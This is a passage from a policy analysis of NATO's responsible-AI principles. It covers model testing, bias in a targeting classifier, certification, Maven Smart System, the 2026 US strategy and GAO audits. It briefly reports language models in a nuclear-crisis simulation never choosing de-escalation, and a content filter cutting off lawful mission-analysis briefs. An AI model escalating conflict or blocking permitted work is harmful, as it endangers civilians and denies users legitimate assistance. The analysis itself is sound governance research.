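Results from one setting may not carry over to another either. In a simulation in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. In the multiple-choice benchmark, a Gemini model related to one of Payne's three chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers. These findings don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different. But anyone certifying a crisis-advice tool would have to test it in the form and on the hardware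 that officers will use. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945 and found that reliability depended heavily on conditions such as degraded information and the compression that lets a model run on smaller machines.

So the objection supports only a weaker conclusion. An Ally can certify an application built on a general-purpose model if it fixes the task, model version, settings, data sources and hardware, and repeats the tests when any of them changes. It can't do this for an open chat window, because an officer using a certified summarising tool may ask it which of three villages to search first, and the tool will probably answer. Software can block some such requests and supervisors can check the logs, but each restriction removes some of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

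Some failures will still appear only once a system is in use. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* proposes a cycle of reporting, analysis and adaptation after deployment to make even unpredictable failures less likely to recur. This fits NATO's commitment to test across the whole life cycle, but the paper accepts that the first accidents may be unavoidable. Such accidents are tolerable with a tool that drafts supply reports, but much less so with one that recommends targets.

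### Bias mitigation

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. In the earlier quiet-road example, the classifier wrongly flagged 495 of 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 5%. If those 9,900 vehicles were split equally between two regions, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in one and 8% in the other, the average would still be 5% and the test report would look the same. But the first region would have 99 false alerts and the second 396, so civilian drivers in the second would be four times as likely to be mistaken for soldiers. If the military vehicles were also evenly split, about one alert in three would be right in the first region and only one in nine in the second.

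The bias mitigation principle covers disparities like this. NATO promises "proactive steps" to minimise "any unintended bias", whether it comes from the data, how developers build a system or how forces use it. In the second region, the cause could lie at any of these stages. The training footage may have come mostly from the first region. The designers may have treated olive-green paint as a sign of a military vehicle, in a place where farmers buy old army trucks. Or the system may have worked well until the war changed who drives where. Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to data processing and design, to use, and to society, which shapes the rest. Even a complete record of past targets is skewed if security forces always watched some communities more closely than others.

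NATO doesn't explain why the 2021 summary singles out individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. In *EDT and the Gender Perspective*, a 2022 NATO briefing on emerging and disruptive technologies, the gender adviser to NATO's military staff gave one reason. Facial recognition could make men "hyper-visible as targets", whether or not they are combatants, and could misidentify women and minorities more often. Civilian evidence probably mattered too, since researchers had shown that facial recognition works less well on people with darker skin.

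SIPRI adds disability, age, class, language and culture to those examples. The classifier's results could also differ by the region where drivers live, which isn't an individual trait but may correlate closely with ethnicity. A tester who broke down the results only by the drivers' gender could miss that disparity entirely.

Bias can make it harder to meet legal duties in two ways. A system may mistake civilians for fighters, which makes it harder to comply with the duty to attack only military targets. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. A system may also fail to detect civilians, such as people in wheelchairs who were missing from its training data. A commander who relies on it will underestimate the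 harm a strike would cause and may approve a disproportionate attack. Data can also go out of date during a conflict, when the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% to as much as 30%, according to figures cited by SIPRI.

According to SIPRI, whether a biased error is a violation depends largely on whether the people responsible could reasonably have foreseen it. Negligence may be enough to breach the duty to take precautions. This gives regional testing some legal weight. Once a report shows the 8% rate, a commander who demands no extra checks in the second region will find it hard to claim that all feasible precautions were taken. SIPRI's findings rest on a literature review, five interviews and a workshop in which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. They show how bias could cause unlawful harm but don't measure how often it has done so.

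More local data would help reduce the disparity, but collecting it may mean more surveillance of the people it should protect. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons away from populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores. Engineers could also make the classifier flag fewer vehicles in the second region, but it would then miss more real military vehicles. Even equal error rates wouldn't make alerts equally trustworthy. If 90 of the 100 military vehicles were in the first region and the false-alarm rate were 5% in both regions, about one alert in four would be correct in the first region and one in 26 in the second. NATO commits to minimising bias but doesn't choose a measure of it. Its 2024 call for quality data that "does not include unintended bias" is less realistic than minimising bias, since SIPRI reports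 wide recognition that no AI system will ever be entirely free of bias.

A more basic objection to talk of bias in targeting is that a targeting system exists to treat some people and objects differently from others. SIPRI gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank, which is biased in a neutral sense, and properly so. A system that flagged fighters and civilians alike would be useless as well as unlawful. NATO therefore had good reason to specify "unintended" bias. The objection doesn't excuse the false alarms in the second region, because the drivers there are civilians too.

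But NATO doesn't specify whether a bias counts as "unintended" when planners chose the criterion deliberately but didn't intend its effect. For example, they may use prepaid phones as an indicator without wanting to endanger migrant workers. It is also unclear whether a bias is still unintended after testers have reported it and a commander has accepted it. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of their eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be prejudice or a fair reading of North Korean strategy, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between the two.

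A deliberately crude criterion, such as treating every man of fighting age in an area as a fighter, seems to fall outside the principle. Only the lawfulness principle would then apply, and the law on this is not clear. Some experts told SIPRI that such general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each target in context, while others stressed that the law gives forces broad discretion over the profiles they use. International humanitarian law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and sex in how forces treat people they hold, but states have not settled whether that ban also applies to choosing targets.

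## How the principles are applied and whether they constrain Allies

Gaps in wording like these matter most when somebody has to approve or reject a particular system. To apply a principle, an organisation needs a requirement specific enough for a system to fail, a test that shows whether the system meets it, someone with the authority to decide, and a consequence for failure. For the vehicle classifier, the requirement might be a false-alarm rate below 3% in every region where forces use it, tested on labelled footage from each region. If the classifier stays out of service until a named official signs off the results, the bias mitigation principle constrains its use. Without the official and the consequence, a measured rate of 8% in one region would not by itself keep the classifier out of service.

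### The review board and its certification standard

NATO gave this work to the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB), which defence ministers agreed on 13 October 2022 to set up. NATO said the board's first task would be a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a company, a university or civil society. The early members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists.

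Under the board's published mandate, people who run AI projects in the NATO Enterprise periodically assess their own work against the six principles. They will also have to comply with the certification standard once the board issues it. Allies may choose to use the board's tools and advice. The board is also instructed not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That is reasonable, since staff tend to work around a review that takes two years. But none of the functions in the mandate lets the board reject a system, and the people assessing each project have an interest in finishing it.

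The certification standard could have supplied much of what was missing. The board began work on it on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected it by the end of that year. It was meant to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. NATO doesn't appear to have announced that the board finished it. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a May 2024 presentation from NATO headquarters, described the board's job as producing standards, assessments and toolkits but listed no completed standard. In November 2026 NATO still called the board the focal point of its efforts to govern AI, without mentioning a standard.

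The board may have finished the standard and kept it internal, as NATO did with the full text of its AI strategy. That would still help NATO's own staff, but NATO also wanted the standard to help industry, and companies couldn't follow it without access to the text. The mandate also calls for a process standard, which certifies that a team followed certain steps. A certified team could still deliver a system that performs badly, such as a classifier that fails in fog.

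### A toolkit and a network of test centres

Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, told a conference in late 2024 that his team had developed a version of its toolkit with NATO. The American original is an interactive checklist that takes programme managers through the relevant law, ethics and good practice. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, the NATO version follows NATO's six principles and isn't public. Johnson hoped that such toolkits would save work, because the United States might not have to recertify a model that another country had certified through a matching process.

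The American toolkit is still online, though "Responsible" in its name has been changed to "Reliable". Tradewind AI's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit* describes it as a self-assessment tool. Self-assessment can help a careful team a great deal but is much less effective when a team is in a hurry.

NATO's planned network of test centres would provide independent measurements. A centre could, for example, jam a drone's control link and record what the drone does next. Without a common standard, though, each centre would have to choose its own pass mark. At the 2025 summit in The Hague, leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into Allied forces within 24 months. The plan includes "NATO standards of approval", but NATO's public description doesn't connect them to the six principles.

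### How NATO's own agency checks a product

The most detailed public account of the principles in practice is by two specialists at the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and builds software for the alliance. In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Street and Bjelogrlic (2024) first ask what happens when the AI is wrong. They list nine kinds of risk, including harm to civilians, breaches of the law of armed conflict, errors that spread to other systems, and embarrassment for the organisation. They also ask how central the system is to the organisation's work.

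The answers put the system in a risk tier, which determines whether each check is required, recommended or unnecessary. The checks cover the data, the model, explainability, fairness, the wider system, the team's working methods and the audit trail. Developers look for overfitting, when a model has learned its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. After deployment, someone has to watch for drift, when conditions change and the patterns the model learned no longer hold. For the riskiest systems, outsiders may repeat the verification.

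Street and Bjelogrlic contrast a tool that gathers public information for a person to consider with one that triggers a missile defence. The first might need little more than a look at its sources and a record of who approved it, while the second would justify stress tests and outside reviewers. Specific measures like these are far more usable than the headings of the six principles alone. Traceability, for example, means keeping a record that lets someone trace the decisions made during development.

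Street and Bjelogrlic's checklist is still weak on authority and consequences. The development team helps choose the tier, and so helps decide how much scrutiny it will face. Street and Bjelogrlic offer the checklist as a guideline and describe no penalty for skipping a step. They also warn that following the process does not guarantee a team will find every problem.

### Maven Smart System NATO

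In March 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System NATO, made by the American company Palantir, which is a hard test of the principles. The system belongs to the alliance itself, so NATO can apply the principles to it even though they are voluntary for Allies. It also supports targeting, where mistakes can kill people. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), it combines intelligence, helps staff follow the battle and plan, and speeds up decisions. Its applications include large language models.

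NCIA completed the purchase of Maven on 25 March, six months after NATO had outlined what it needed, making it one of the fastest procurements in the alliance's history. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reported that Allies agreed to buy from Palantir without competing bids. A representative of NATO's operational headquarters said that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. NATO planned to demonstrate it at that year's interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, not to test it officially there.

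More testing followed, including in a large exercise called Steadfast Deterrence. Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). This meant that NCIA had met all the operational command's requirements. Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared Maven to run on the alliance's classified network.

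Unlike the self-assessments, security accreditation has NATO rules to meet, a board outside the project that decides whether a system meets them, and a consequence for failing, since a system that fails can't run on the network. But accreditation only covers the protection of information and networks, so a secure system can still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. No public assessment of Maven against the six principles was found.

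Officials have spoken more generally about human decisions and accountability. Ash Lubecke, the American officer in charge of AI in NATO's Maven task force, argued that machines must pass data directly to one another. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lubecke added that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the outcome if a fight goes badly. Lubecke was describing how forces could coordinate quickly, not setting a rule for opening fire. The remark fits a loose reading of governability, under which a person can step in, but it would worry an Ally that wants a person to authorise every engagement.

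Lubecke's example of built-in control is more reassuring. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can attach a tag that keeps the image out of Maven's targeting workflows. The software then enforces the restriction, so officers don't have to remember it. But the tag covers only that image, and a building shown in it could still be targeted using another Ally's photograph. The tag also doesn't record why an officer trusted a particular recommendation, which an investigator would want to know after a bad strike.

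Maven has more than 10,000 users, and NATO can connect it to any AI model. It supports models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and more are planned. Each new model would need a new assessment.

### The American strategy of January 2026

NATO can give orders to its own agencies, but it is harder for it to constrain the United States, whose principles served as the model for NATO's. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In the section on "Responsible AI", Hegseth promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

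The strategy does not fully define responsible AI, but it requires models to be free of "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Department of War (2026) gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to every contract for AI services.

Hegseth mainly argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so he wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. The core of the objectivity rule is sensible, because a commander who asks about an enemy's plans needs an accurate answer even if it is unwelcome. A government can fairly object to a company using its usage policies to decide which lawful missions the government's forces may plan. The objection is also practical, because a content filter cut off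 briefs in the mission-analysis tests.

"Any lawful use" terms don't breach NATO's principles, none of which calls for suppliers to limit what their customers do. But these terms remove an outside check and make the law the contract's main limit on use, while five of NATO's six principles go beyond lawfulness. The objectivity rule could also conflict with bias mitigation. If engineers adjust a model because it misidentifies one ethnic group more often than others, an official could call that either a correction or ideological tuning, and the strategy doesn't explain how to distinguish the two.

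Reliability is under more direct pressure. Hegseth tells the department to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Many of the American rules that implement the principles are department policy, so the board could waive them. Thirty days also leaves little time to repeat tests on a new model.

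The 2020 American principles nevertheless appear to remain in force on paper. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticised the strategy for omitting ethics, but noted that it doesn't explicitly rescind the department's preference for human control over autonomous weapons. Nine months later the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still treated the principles as current. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing them. The American toolkit still checks projects against them. But Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so the strategy will probably prevail where it conflicts with the principles.

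### What the auditors found

The Pentagon had trouble carrying out its principles well before January. In 2022 it drew up 64 lines of effort for responsible AI, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), those ten posts included an AI ethicist. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because officials were busy with a toolkit for generative AI. It still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

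GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. Nine had set up, or started to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that four respondents said none of their system's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, the six themes that guide how it applies the principles. Four had not identified operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use.

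The survey shows that a military with published principles, a public toolkit and a dedicated office can still run AI projects with no matching requirement. Smaller Allies with fewer specialists could easily do worse. The survey's ten cases, out of at least 378, can't represent the whole department, and it ended in August 2025, so it doesn't measure the effect of Hegseth's strategy. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the office's staffing needs.

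### Has Washington left the consensus?

Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder of ICDS, an Estonian defence research centre, argued in November 2026 that the United States had "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". They point to Hegseth's strategy and to the White House's 2026 national security memorandum, which calls for faster military adoption of frontier models. They argue that Washington now puts speed first and rejects regulatory limits, while Europeans care more about introducing AI safely and accountably. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from America would comply with the shared principles. Eglit and her co-authors conclude that European Allies must be able to use advanced military AI without the United States.

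They are right about the direction of American policy, but "cast aside" is a little too strong. The United States has not publicly withdrawn from NATO's principles, and Hegseth's insistence on lawful use is consistent with the first principle. The contrast with Europe is also less sharp than they suggest. European leaders endorsed NATO's 24-month adoption plan, which NATO describes as helping Allies to "accept risk".

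The assumption about weapons is the more serious problem. Suppose a European defence ministry buys an American surveillance drone whose software changes every month. The Pentagon may have waived some of the tests, while the European ministry's lawyers still want test results for each version. The ministry can ask for them in its own contract, but a country ordering twelve drones has much less bargaining power than one ordering thousands.

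### Whether voluntary principles can constrain anyone

The simplest objection to voluntary principles is that governments can ignore them and will follow only those they would have followed anyway. The American case supports this objection, because the principles gave other Allies no way to stop the United States when it changed its priorities. Defenders reply that the principles work indirectly, by influencing what governments buy and which systems they agree to connect.

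A procurement contract can make a political commitment legally binding, at least on the supplier. A ministry buying the vehicle classifier could demand error rates for each region, access to test data, usable logs, notice of every change to the model and the right to withhold payment if a new version fails. But the contract can't make an officer question a bad alert, or stop a headquarters from using the classifier in a city where nobody has tested it. And if the buyer and the supplier both prefer to skip a test, neither has a reason to enforce the clause that requires it.

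Governments also have to know which terms to ask for. In a separate review of federal AI purchasing, GAO found that officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, were not prepared to collect lessons from past purchases because their policies didn't require it. They were missing chances to reuse good terms on data rights and testing. Governments can also use the same contracts to pursue different priorities. Hegseth made fast model updates and objectivity "primary" criteria for buying AI, which weakens van Weel's hope of a single standard for suppliers, since the alliance's biggest military buyer is now asking for something else.

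Shared standards influence Allies more strongly, because an Ally that wants its drones to feed a NATO network has to meet the network's rules. Johnson's idea of mutual recognition would add an incentive, since a country with good test records could avoid a second round of certification. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO’s digital arsenal* warns that whoever defines the standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. The European Union is also developing its own approach to governing military AI. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that the main danger is unmanaged divergence between the NATO and EU approaches, which could leave forces less ready in a crisis.

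Interoperability also constrains Allies unequally. A coalition can refuse to connect a small country's drone that lacks test records, but it would find it much harder to refuse American satellites or intelligence that it can't replace. The indirect pressure is therefore weakest on the United States, whose choices matter most to the other Allies.

The charge is therefore too sweeping, though it is largely right about the principles as they stand. Governments can use them to shape contracts and technical rules, but NATO has not published a common standard that would make this routine. It may soon have a good opportunity to change that. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, Allies announced more than $40 billion of investment in counter-drone capabilities over five years, along with a marketplace for "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible" systems. If those tests covered the six principles, a company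 whose product failed would lose access to the marketplace. NATO's public description of the marketplace does not mention the principles.
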